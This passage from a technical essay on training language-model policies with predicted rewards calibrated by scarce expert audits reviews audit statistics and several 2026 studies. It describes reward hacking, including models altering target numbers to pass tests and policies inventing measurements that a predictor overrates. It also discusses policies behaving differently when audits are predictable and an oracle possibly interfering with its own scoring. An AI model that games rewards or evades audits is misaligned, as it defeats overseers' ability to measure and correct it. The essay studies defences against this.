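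Li and colleagues also trained models with the corrected reward, without dividing by the spread. The models solved arithmetic puzzles by writing a solution file that an automatic test then checked, and they could cheat by changing the target number in the file. A stricter check, standing in for the audit, examined 28% of the answers that passed the test. A caught answer received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94, where 1.2 is the reward for passing and −0.8 is the penalty for cheating. This reduced cheating to below 1% of answers in all three runs, but the models solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with a biased method on the same audit budget. Another unbiased method, which corrects a whole group of answers at once, trailed the biased method by 8.0 to 11.5 points.

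Checking every passing answer gave accuracy within about two points of the biased method's. The update that the unbiased methods aim for is therefore a good one, and the loss in accuracy comes from the randomness of partial audits and the way they are spread over the answers. Li and colleagues couldn't identify which part of the randomness causes the loss. Their setting was also much easier than the running example. Their audit probability q was 0.28, which makes the factor (1 − q)/q equal to 2.6, compared with 99 when q is 0.01. Their stricter check was a program that returned its result immediately.

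A compromise is to apply only a share of the correction. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, studied this for training on many labels from an AI model and a few from people. If the method has to be unbiased, its noise can't fall below a floor that depends on the number of human labels, n, no matter how many AI labels the developer adds. Let B be the systematic error that the AI labels introduce, and S the noise per human label that the AI labels can't explain. The best share of the correction is then

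a = B²/(B² + S/n)

The share is close to 0 when n is small, so training relies mostly on the predictions, and it approaches 1 as human labels accumulate. The same reasoning applies to the reports. If the prediction error is constant within one kind of report, the best share is about 0.5 after one audit of that kind and about 0.9 after ten.

Most schemes go further and keep the verdicts out of the reward. The 200 audits train the predictor, which spreads their information across many similar reports, and the policy gets a reward between 0 and 1 every time. The developer gives up the corrected reward's guarantee of being right on average, even for errors that nobody has thought of. A corrected predictor is only as good as its generalization from 200 examples. If a flaw can't be detected from its inputs, the predictor can learn from the verdicts only how often reports of that sort fail.

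### How much 200 audits can measure

Audits also measure the predictor's error, since the average of P − V over a random sample of reports estimates the average over all of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the spread of the individual errors divided by the square root of the number of audits. A realistic spread is 0.4, which is what a calibrated predictor has on reports it scores at 0.8, since 80% of them pass (an error of −0.2) and 20% fail (an error of 0.8). With 200 audits, the standard error is 0.4/√200, or about 0.03.

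Suppose that P averages 0.62 over all 20,000 reports and is 0.12 too high on average in the audits. The estimated average verdict is then 0.50, with a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.56. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call the correction of 0.12 the rectifier and show that the interval is valid without any assumption about how the predictor works. Half the reports pass, so the verdicts have a spread of 0.5, and an estimate from the audits alone would have a standard error of 0.035. Using the predictions narrows the interval only a little, about as much as 110 extra audits would. A predictor whose errors had a spread of 0.2 would narrow it as much as more than 1,000 extra audits.

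The estimate is much less precise over a short stretch of training. With two audits per step, ten steps provide only 20 audits, and the standard error rises to 0.09. A developer can then barely tell whether P has become 0.1 too high since last week.

The average error is also the wrong thing to rely on in training. If the predictor scores every report 0.12 too high, the baseline also rises by 0.12, and r − b doesn't change. The harmful errors are the ones that differ between reports, and an average error of zero can hide them. If 5% of the reports contain invented measurements, and the predictor overrates these by 0.57 and underrates the rest by 0.03, the average error is zero (0.05 × 0.57 = 0.95 × 0.03), but the policy learns to invent measurements. As it does so more often, the average error rises above zero.

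Of 200 random audits, about ten would fall on reports with invented measurements. That is enough to notice an error of 0.57 if someone thinks to group the audits by this flaw. If only 0.5% of reports had the flaw, there would be a 37% chance that none of them was audited.

Developers can raise the audit probability q for reports on which they expect the predictor to be unreliable, and the corrected reward still works if each report uses its own q. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) set q in proportion to the expected size of the error, and in their experiments this took over 80% fewer labels than ordinary sampling. The method is risky when the predictor is confident and wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that the variance becomes very large when the audit probability is small and the actual error is large, and proposes a rule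 that never does worse than sampling evenly. The risk is greater when the policy is learning, because training favors the reports that the predictor overrates. Researchers have since tested where audits help most against such a policy.

### Choosing after the report exists

All of this assumes random selection. In ordinary machine learning, developers label some data, train a system on it and deploy it. The system can then fail because it meets cases that differ from its training data, or because it learned to use clues that only worked in the training data. Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on the website Arbital, explains how random selection avoids this. If any case may become training data, and a random draw decides which ones do only after the system has acted, "there can't be any noticeable difference between the training and test data." A system that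 behaves well on the sampled cases must then behave well on the rest.

The policy must not be able to predict, while writing a report, whether that report will be audited. If the developer audited every hundredth report, or only reports under 30 pages, the policy could come to write careful reports when an audit was likely and careless ones otherwise, even without deliberately planning to. Recalibration would make the predictor accurate on the kind of report that gets audited, and training would then remove flaws from those reports while rewarding them in others. Drawing the audit sample after the reports are written prevents this. Christiano thought that strict measures would usually be overkill and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographic random number generator for the draw.

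The guarantee is about how often bad reports occur, so a rare one can easily escape audit. With q = 0.01, the policy could write 69 reports with a particular flaw before there was a 50% chance that at least one had been audited, and about 300 before the chance reached 95%. A random 1% audit therefore offers little protection when a single bad report could do serious harm.

Deciding at random whether to audit each report also makes the number of audits unpredictable. For 20,000 reports, there would usually be between 172 and 228 audits, taking 3,440 to 4,560 hours of expert time. Skalnes and Oberst show that auditing a fixed number of randomly chosen reports gives estimates that are no noisier in large samples, and less noisy when the predictor has a consistent bias. A developer could let the policy finish each batch of 200 reports and then pick two at random to audit.

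### When old verdicts still count

The guarantee covers the policy that wrote the sampled reports, but training has usually changed that policy by the time the verdicts arrive. The verdicts may not be informative about the new policy's reports, and researchers in medicine and economics have studied this kind of problem for decades. Doctors often can't wait years to see whether a treatment saves lives, so they measure a surrogate outcome, such as tumor size.

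*Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, gives the criterion that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed for a valid surrogate: it should capture all of the dependence of the final outcome on the treatment. In the language of the reports, let X be everything that the predictor sees and θ the policy that wrote the report. Old verdicts remain valid for a new policy if

Pr(V | X, θ) = Pr(V | X)

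Two reports that look the same to the predictor must have the same chance of passing the review, whichever version of the policy wrote them.

A treatment can improve a surrogate while worsening the outcome it stands for. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes two trials, in 1989 and 1992, of heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to a digital platform could raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention. According to *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020), Prentice's criterion for a valid surrogate holds if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and no unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate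 and the outcome.

For AI outputs, the condition can hold almost automatically. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) assumes that the choice of language model affects the score only through the text it generates. If the predictor reads the whole report and the reviewers judge nothing else, the condition holds, because reviewers treat the same text the same way whoever wrote it. It can fail when reviewers look at something the predictor doesn't, such as data files. Suppose 90% of audited reports with a neat table of measurements pass, because the early policy usually took the measurements. A later policy invents the table more often, and the pass rate falls to 40%. The reports look the same, so the predictor still gives them 0.9. Adding the data files or the policy's work log to the predictor's inputs could fix this.

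A second limit remains even if the predictor reads everything. Jin and Syrgkanis's result covers only the kinds of outputs that already have scores. If the new policy writes reports unlike any audited before, the old verdicts are still correct but provide little evidence about the new reports, so the predictor has to extrapolate.

Economists have had some success with surrogates. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome, which reduces the risk that an effect bypasses a single measure. In a job training experiment in California, employment rates from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of a direct estimate from the long-term data.

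The closest parallel to training a policy on predicted verdicts is *The Boston Globe*'s attempt to keep its digital subscribers, described in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020). The aim was to choose which subscribers should get a discount in order to maximize long-term revenue. The team predicted that revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, then chose the targeting rule that did best on the predictions. In the first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, this rule did as well, within statistical error, as one chosen later from the actual long-term outcomes. The predicted outcomes also gave better results than short-term measures alone. In a second experiment, with 95,000 subscribers, the team kept assigning some offers at random so that it could update the rule if conditions changed. It estimated the gain at $4–5 million over three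 years.

This is encouraging, but the rule only chose whether to send a discount or, in the second experiment, which of six offers to send. A language model can choose among countless texts, so training has far more chances to find one that the predictor overrates.

### The cost of a three-week wait

Some audits take much longer than the two and a half days assumed so far, for example because a reviewer has to repeat a laboratory measurement. If an audit takes three weeks and each training step takes an hour, the policy goes through 504 updates before the verdict arrives.

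Policies can change a lot in far fewer updates. In a coding experiment by Li and colleagues, models cheated in about a quarter of their answers at the start. Without audits, that share averaged 53% over the last ten of 40 steps. In one of Ye and Benton's experiments, the predictor learned the expert's numerical scores but not the written feedback. Overoptimization set in within 200 steps each time they trained against a fresh version of the predictor. At an hour per step, 200 steps take a little over eight days, so the results of a three-week audit would arrive long after the problem began.

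The developer can pause training during an audit or continue. Pausing keeps the verdicts relevant, since they describe nearly the same policy that will use the correction. But in a run of 100 steps with a three-week pause after every 20, the four pauses add 12 weeks of waiting to about four days of computation. Continuing adds no delay, but each correction to the predictor is then based on a policy from 504 steps earlier. How much that matters depends on the condition from surrogate outcomes and on how far the new reports have moved from the audited ones. Developers therefore often compromise by using short training rounds and recalibrating frequently.

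Delay also makes it harder to put verdicts into the reward. When V arrives, the correction applies to a report that the current policy might never write. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adjusts for this kind of change in policy by weighting the correction by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking an action to the old policy's. For a long report, that ratio is a product of thousands of per-word ratios, so it is usually close to zero and occasionally enormous. A late verdict is therefore more useful as a training example for the predictor than as a correction to the reward.

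### Hiding the prediction from the reviewer

An audit measures the predictor's error only if the reviewer would have reached the same verdict without knowing P. Suppose a report deserves 0.4, the predictor gives it 0.8, and a reviewer who sees that number moves halfway toward it. The recorded verdict is 0.6, so the audit measures an error of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and each recalibration on such verdicts removes only half of the predictor's remaining error. If the reviewer defers to the prediction entirely, any score looks accurate. The developer should store P before the review starts and reveal it only after the reviewer has recorded V.

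The general problem is the self-fulfilling prediction, a forecast that comes true because people read it and act on it. It came up in a debate about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. One proposal, the counterfactual oracle, scores the system only on occasions when nobody sees its answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) points out that this amounts to Christiano's scheme, with continual learning from a random sample of cases. Dai added that the people who supply the correct answer may see the question, but the oracle must not influence them, so its answer has to stay isolated until the training program compares the two.

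In the audit scheme, the report and its task are the question and P is the answer. Isolation keeps the predictor from influencing V, but the policy can still influence it, because reviewers have to read the policy's report, which may mislead them.

The discussion under Dai's post is about whether isolation is enough. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that a physical system computes the comparison, and a capable oracle might interfere with it. Christiano replied that ordinary training doesn't reward such interference. A model that attempted it would have acquired goals other than the ones training selected for, and that problem arises under any training method. Dai came to think that the oracle would have to be "a rather unnatural kind of agent," one that behaves as if it had no influence over the correct answer even if it did.

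Another worry in that discussion applies to the predictor, because P can still influence verdicts in one way when it is hidden from reviewers. P is the policy's reward, so today's scores affect which reports the policy writes next month and how easy their verdicts are to predict. In principle, a predictor could lower its future errors by steering the policy toward reports that are easy to judge. Christiano said most algorithms in use optimize performance within one episode (here, one prediction) and gain nothing from such steering. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought a model might still learn an objective that extends to later episodes, because such models may be simpler or easier for training to find.

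## Training against a predictor that is updated along the way

In 2026 several groups trained policies on predicted verdicts for dozens or hundreds of steps, and most of them corrected the predictor with real verdicts during training. Each study replaced the extended review with a faster source of verdicts, so the researchers could collect enough real verdicts to see where the predictions went wrong. Ye and Benton used grades from a much stronger AI model. LM2LM, the method in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used the measured result of an experiment, as did Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used the answer key to a set of math problems and adjusted their predictor only once, before training began.

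| Study | What the policy writes | Predictor | Stand-in for the extended review | When the predictor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Benton | Short stories; research plans | The policy's own model before training | A stronger model's grade | When the expert's scores fall, or every 250 to 800 steps |
| *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* | Changes to a training recipe | GPT-6 Sol with past results in its prompt | A real training run | After steps 16, 40 and 64 |
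| Yang and colleagues | Machine learning programs | The policy's own model before training | Running the program | Every step |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Answers to math problems | A larger judge model | The answer key | Never during training |

Updating a reward model on the policy's latest outputs is an older practice. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes updating both the reward models and the policies every week with fresh human feedback. That feedback consisted of people's quick judgments about which answer they preferred. In the newer studies, the predictor is trained to match verdicts that take far more work to produce than its predictions.

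### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton set up two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on topics of one to five words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an AI safety project and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored the output from 0 to 100. The predictor started as a copy of the untrained policy.

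The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to find out how much there was to gain. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. Further training made the outputs nearly identical, so they stopped the runs by hand before that point. They judged each method that relied less on the expert by the share of these gains it recovered.

A simpler method is to give the predictor the expert's grading instructions and never update it. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). These figures overstate what a developer would get by relying on the predictor alone, because the researchers had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before its score dropped. Without those checks, the developer would have trained past that point.

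### Updating the grader's instructions

The first way to update the predictor leaves its parameters alone and rewrites its prompt. The loop for stories went as follows:

1. The current policy writes new stories, and the expert grades them.
2. A strong model reads ten of these stories, along with the expert's and the predictor's gradings, and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with scoring instructions. It does this 20 times, and the researchers keep the three rubrics that bring the predictor closest to the expert on 800 other graded stories.
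3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the predictor's scores, averaged over several gradings of each story.
4. The expert grades 100 new stories. If the average score has dropped by less than one standard deviation, the loop goes back to step 3. Otherwise training stops and the loop starts again from step 1 with fresh feedback.

For stories, four rounds of this recovered up to 35% of the gap and used about 3,000 expert grades, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. For plans, three rounds also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer grades. But training against the predictor with no updates had already recovered 39% of the gap for plans, so the rubrics added nothing there.

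In both tasks, almost all of the improvement came in the first round. By the later rounds of the story task, the predictor was giving nearly every story close to its top score, even with a new rubric, which left the policy little to learn from. Ye and Benton concluded that a predictor becomes harder to correct through its prompt once a policy has trained against it.

Most of the 3,000 grades were used to choose between rubrics and check for overoptimization, and very few to teach the predictor. Showing it graded examples instead of a rubric was largely ineffective, except for stories, where separate examples for each topic also recovered about 35%, using around 5,000 grades. Ye and Benton also tried picking outputs for feedback at random, by how much the predictor's repeated scores varied, and by how far the predictor and the expert disagreed. None of these methods made the predictor agree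 with the expert more.

### Retraining the grader

The second way is to fine-tune the predictor on the expert's grades. It first trains on grades of the untrained policy's outputs. Then, at fixed intervals, the expert grades a fresh batch from the current policy, and the predictor trains on those grades too. The researchers didn't wait for the expert's scores to fall before updating, because the fine-tuned predictors stayed reliable for much longer.

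| Task and setting | Expert grades at the start | Training steps between updates | New grades per update | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

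For stories, full recovery took 3 times fewer expert grades than direct training, and 80% recovery took up to 20 times fewer. For plans, full recovery took 10 times fewer.

Even with these large savings, the developer in the running example would need far more grading than it can do. One-twentieth of 100,000 grades is 5,000, which would take 100,000 hours at 20 hours each, or 25 times the developer's 4,000-hour budget. A much smaller first batch might not work either. In the story task, fine-tuning on a small number of grades made the predictor agree with the expert less than before, and agreement improved only with thousands of samples and several passes through them.

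Ye and Benton also took the predictors from successive rounds of the story task and trained a new policy from scratch against each one, without updating the predictor further. The predictor from the first round, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, didn't recover the full gap, but those from rounds two and three did. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from an untrained policy. The later ones agreed more once the policy had trained for several hundred steps, presumably because they had already seen the kinds of stories that training leads to. A developer who plans to train several policies on similar tasks could therefore reuse the audits from the first run.

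### Why a critique taught more than a score

The expert gave a critique and a number, and the researchers tested them separately. In one version, the predictor learned from the critique alone. It read a story and the expert's critique, then wrote its own grading. The researchers threw out any grading that mentioned the critique and trained the predictor on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on both the critique and the number with the same amount of data.

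In the opposite version, the predictor learned only the numbers, with as many samples as in the heavy setting. Overoptimization returned within 200 steps after every update. Each update restored the predictor's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but that agreement fell again as soon as the policy changed.

A likely explanation is that a critique identifies what is wrong with a story, which also helps in judging stories the policy hasn't written yet. Many features of a story can predict its score without being the reason for it, and a predictor that relies on those features will fail when the policy learns to produce them. However, the predictor trained on numbers scored each story right after reading it, while the others first wrote their own critiques, so some of their advantage may come from that extra reasoning rather than from what they learned in training.

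Either way, a reviewer who has spent 20 hours on a technical report should write down the reasons for the verdict as well as V itself, since this takes little extra time.

### Estimating in advance whether a predictor will hold up

Running the whole training process is an expensive way to find out that a predictor is poor. Ye and Benton derived a quicker estimate. Let A<sub>P</sub> be the predicted verdict of an output minus the average predicted verdict for the same task, and let A<sub>V</sub> be the same difference for real verdicts. A small update changes the probability π of each output by about η × π × A<sub>P</sub>, where η is the size of the update. Summing over outputs, the average real verdict changes by about

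η × E[V × A<sub>P</sub>] = η × E[A<sub>V</sub> × A<sub>P</sub>]

The two sides are equal because A<sub>P</sub> averages to zero within each task. So the update should improve the real verdict if the predictor and the expert tend to rank outputs for the same task similarly, and worsen it if they tend to rank them in opposite orders.

The correlation between A<sub>P</sub> and A<sub>V</sub> was useful for choosing between similar predictors. Rubrics with a higher initial correlation usually led to better policies. The correlation fell during training, and it fell faster for predictors that were easier to exploit. But the estimate was too optimistic as a forecast, because it almost always predicted improvement, even while the expert's scores were dropping. In some later rounds, the scores fell although the correlation was positive. One possible reason is that quality in these tasks rises slowly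 but can collapse suddenly, for example when the policy starts to write incoherent or extremely long text.

Measuring the correlation cleanly took around 1,000 expert grades, several of them for the same task. The random audits in the running example would be poorly suited to this because they would rarely cover two reports from the same task. If the policy writes four reports for each of 5,000 tasks, a random 1% of the reports will contain only about three such pairs (5,000 tasks × 6 pairs × 0.01²). Auditing all four reports for 50 randomly chosen tasks also takes 200 audits but gives 300 pairs, and each report still has a 1% chance of being audited. However, the audits then cover fewer tasks.

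Ye and Benton point out that they studied only two tasks, ran each method once or twice, and got results that varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. A language model's grades are also simpler than a human expert's preferences. In the research-plan task, the predictor and the expert were both Claude models, which may have made the expert easier to predict.

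### Predicting the gain from an experiment

LM2LM replaces the stronger model's opinion with a measurement. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests changes to the recipe for training a language model, such as a different learning-rate schedule or a different layout of the model's layers. The verdict is the gain, which is how much the change reduces the trained model's error in predicting text. Measuring it requires training a model from scratch with the change, which takes about 45 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 486 million parameters. An ordinary reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 such verdicts, which the researchers estimated would cost more than $16 million.

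The predictor is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with records of past experiments in its prompt, which is the technique that Wang and colleagues tested. Its parameters never change. For each suggestion it predicts a gain, written ĝ, and the main part of the reward is

r = clip(ĝ / τ, −6, 6)

Here τ is set for each task as the larger of the variation between repeated runs of the original recipe and the typical spread of the predicted gains. Dividing by τ makes rewards comparable between tasks, and clipping them to between −6 and 6 keeps a few extreme predictions from dominating. The program adds a small bonus to suggestions whose kind of idea is rare in their group. A suggestion that repeats an earlier experiment ranks below all the new ones, and one that can't be turned into working code gets −6.

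Real results never enter the reward directly, so there is nothing like the 1/q correction from the last section. The policy's own prompts include some of the results that the researchers collected before training, but the results of later audits reach the policy only by changing what the predictor reads. The schedule was:

- Before training, the researchers ran 100 experiments from a curated library of ideas and put the results in the predictor's prompt.
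- The policy trained for 96 steps and wrote 2,048 new suggestions every 8 steps, or about 25,000 in all.
- After steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers ran 31, 38 and 31 of the policy's suggestions, chosen from those with the highest predicted gains, and added the results to the records.

That makes 200 real runs, 100 of which were audits of the policy's own suggestions. The audits covered about 0.4% of what the policy wrote. The experiments and predictions cost $40,100, and training the policy brought the total to $56,100.

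The final test used 78 research situations from ten tasks kept out of training. Each method made four suggestions per situation, and the researchers ran all of them. Sixty situations concerned models that write one word at a time, and 18 concerned diffusion language models, which fill in several words at once. The table gives the average gain in thousandths of a bit per byte for the one-word-at-a-time models and in hundredths of a nat per token, a similar measure of error, for the diffusion models.

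| Method | Average gain, word by word | Harmful suggestions | Average gain, diffusion | Harmful suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | −7.9 | 70.4% | −4.2 | 59.7% |
| Same, with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.0 | 40.8% | 4.0 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% | 2.0 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results | 6.2 | 29.6% | 4.9 | 0% |
| Policy fine-tuned to imitate the 300 past suggestions | −12.2 | 71.5% | −3.1 | 54.2% |
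| Policy fine-tuned only on those that had worked | −23.0 | 66.5% | −3.7 | 52.8% |
| LM2LM | 17.1 | 39.2% | 7.1 | 7.6% |

LM2LM did better than the methods that relied on the 300 past results, and it cost slightly less because collecting those results cost $60,000. Its policy also made better suggestions than GPT-6 Sol, the model that graded them to supply the rewards. Judging a suggestion seems to be easier than coming up with a good one, at least here.

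LM2LM's average gain of 17.1 comes mostly from 12 situations involving the Qwen3 family of models, where it averaged 67.6. Over the other 48 word-by-word situations it averaged 4.4, while the best alternative reached 3.1. On the NanoChat family, its suggestions were slightly harmful on average (−1.9), while GPT-6 Sol with past results gained 0.7. The Qwen3 result doesn't depend on past experience with that family. When the researchers removed Qwen3 from both the training tasks and the records, LM2LM still averaged 53.7 on it, and the next best method averaged 21.6.

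### With and without updates

To see what the updates contributed, the researchers extended training to 128 steps, with a fourth update that brought the total to 236 real runs. They compared this with a version whose predictor kept its first 100 records throughout. At several points they ran four suggestions for each word-by-word test situation and counted how often the predictor had ranked two of them correctly, which would happen half the time by chance.

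The fixed predictor got 72% of the pairs right at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than chance, because training had steered the policy toward suggestions that the predictor overrated. The updated predictor stayed between 61% and 69%. Errors matter most for the suggestions that training makes more likely, which are those the predictor rates above their group's average. Of the suggestions that the fixed predictor rated this way, 18% were really below average at step 16 and 55% at step 128. For the updated predictor, the figure stayed between 30% and 36% at the points where the researchers compared the two.

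The two policies had diverged by then, so some of this difference might come from one of them writing suggestions that are harder to judge. To check, the researchers scored the updated run's suggestions twice, once with the original 100 records in the prompt and once with the latest records. At step 128, accuracy was 44% with the original records and 61% with the latest ones, so the difference came from the new records.

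For example, the policy suggested changing how much text a NanoChat model processes between two optimizer updates to its parameters. None of the 100 initial records covered this change. The predictor gave it a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but its real reward on the test situations was about −1.46. At the start of training, about 30% of the policy's NanoChat suggestions included it.

With the fixed predictor, that share rose to 79% by step 64. With the updated predictor, the first round of audits ran seven suggestions that included the change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then lowered the change's reward to −1.66. The policy responded slowly, and the share peaked at 45% at step 24 before falling to 8% by step 64. At step 96, the policy trained with the updated predictor did better than the one trained with the fixed predictor in all 17 NanoChat test situations.

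Updating the predictor helped the final policy less than the gap in ranking accuracy suggests. A predictor that received all 200 results before training, with the extra 100 coming from random suggestions, and was never updated produced a policy with an average gain of 14.8 in the word-by-word situations at step 96, against 17.1 with updates. Most of the benefit of the 200 experiments was therefore available without updating the predictor during training.

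### Auditing the favorites or a random sample

LM2LM audits the suggestions that the predictor rates highest by running real experiments on them. Mistakes on these suggestions would do the most damage to training, but estimating the predictor's average error would require a random sample. When the researchers instead ran the same number of experiments on randomly chosen suggestions from the current policy, the average gain in the word-by-word situations dropped from 17.1 to 10.8.

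The NanoChat change partly explains this. By chance, the first random sample contained no suggestions with that change, so the predictor kept rewarding it until the second update. The change peaked at 80% of NanoChat suggestions, almost twice its peak with targeted audits, and was still in 24% of them at step 72.

The rest comes from bad luck. One randomly chosen suggestion replaced a component of a model from the OLMo-3 family and happened to reduce the error on its task by 1.43%. With this result in its prompt, the predictor began to reward the same change on other OLMo-3 tasks, where it usually did harm. The change appeared in 53% of the OLMo-3 suggestions in the final test and made the models worse on average. The average gain for the family was −6.4, compared with 7.4 under targeted audits.

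OLMo-3 accounts for 29 of the 60 word-by-word situations, so a drop of 13.8 there lowers the overall average by about 6.7, which is more than the 6.2 difference between the two ways of choosing audits. This weakens the comparison as evidence for targeted audits. A top-rated suggestion can also succeed by luck on one task and mislead the predictor about others, which weakens the evidence further. Running each influential experiment a second time, or on a second task, would guard against such lucky results whichever way audits are chosen.

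### Putting some real results into the reward

Yang and colleagues used real results both to reward their policies and to correct the predictor. The policies wrote programs for machine learning competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The verdict was the program's score when it ran. The predictor was the policy's original model, which read the program and guessed the score. The researchers ran every program in about 10% of the groups of programs.

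Those runs served two purposes. First, they produced pairs of predicted and real scores, and the training program fitted a curve to these pairs to convert predicted scores into estimates of real ones. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 had an average real score of 0.5, the curve would replace 0.8 with 0.5. The training program refitted the curve at every step with the new pairs. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, so it can't reverse the predictor's ranking. Where that ranking is wrong, the best-fitting curve is flat, so all programs in that range get the same reward and the policy stops learning from the predictor's mistake.

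Second, the groups with real scores entered the update directly, with more weight than the others. The weight was

1 + e² / e₀²

where e² is the current average squared error of the corrected predictions and e₀² is the same quantity at the end of a short warm-up phase. The weight is therefore 2 when the predictor is as accurate as it was after the warm-up, and it rises to 3 if the squared error doubles. When the predictor gets worse, training relies more on real results.

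The table gives results for a smaller and a larger policy. The percentile is the average position of the policy's programs on the competitions' real leaderboards, on tasks held out of training.

| Source of the reward | Smaller policy: GPU-hours | Percentile | Larger policy: GPU-hours | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Running every program | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
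| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Corrected predictions plus 10% real runs | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

The corrected version did at least as well as running every program, with about a third of the computation. A second benchmark gave the same ordering. Mixing the real and predicted scores without the curve or the extra weight reached only 13.5 and 16.8, barely better than predictions alone. Adding only the curve raised these results to 15.7 and 19.4, and adding only the extra weight raised them to 14.9 and 18.0. The real runs helped mainly by correcting the predictor, which supports the usual choice of keeping verdicts out of the reward when verdicts are few.

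### A judge that was calibrated once

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested how far a developer can get without updating the predictor. They trained a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on math problems, using a 27-billion-parameter predictor from FuturixAI, where they work. The predictor reads the problem and the answer and gives a probability that the answer is correct, without generating any text. They ran it twice on each answer, swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and averaged the two probabilities, because such models often favor the option in one position.

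They then fitted an adjustment with two numbers, a and b:

P = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here p is the averaged probability, logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and σ is the inverse of logit. The fitted values were a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turn a raw probability of 0.8 into about 0.71. The abstract describes this as calibration "with about a hundred labels," and around 100 were nearly enough in tests on fixed data. But the training runs used 1,024 labeled answers written by four other models, and the adjustment stayed fixed afterward.

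After 100 steps, the researchers tested each policy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| The 27-billion-parameter model that the judge was built from, with the same calibration procedure | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training on the calibrated judge's rewards worked as well as training on the answer key, though the judge never saw the key. The random-reward run shows that not just any training would have produced the gain. Over the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of overoptimization. However, the run was short, and the judge has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy. Ye and Benton's predictors,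 which were no stronger than their policies, failed within a few hundred steps when they were not updated.

The experiment also doesn't show that better calibration produces a better policy. On a standard measure, the judge's calibration error was about half that of the model it was built from (0.074 against 0.141), but the 1.3-point difference between the resulting policies could be due to chance. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which limited how much a better ranking could help.

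On difficult problems, training with the judge worked less well than training with the answer key. The researchers selected 1,758 training problems that the untrained policy solved at most three times in eight attempts, and trained new policies only on those for 50 steps. The policy trained with the judge reached 74.1% on MATH500, and the one trained with the answer key reached 75.3%. That gap could also be chance, but the judge's policy was also less accurate on the training problems over the last ten steps, at 19.6% compared with 23.0%.

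The judge had become overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. The adjustment came from a set in which 36% of the answers were correct, and it didn't carry over to a set where correct answers were half as common. The forecasters in the replication competition made a similar mistake when the replication rate fell. The rewards in this run also included partial credit for how far an answer got before its first error. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0.

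Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about 100 labeled answers to hard problems. They found some evidence for this on computer code, where 100 labels reduced the judge's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. They ran each training setup only once, and only on math, where an answer key makes a predictor unnecessary.

### Slow human verdicts

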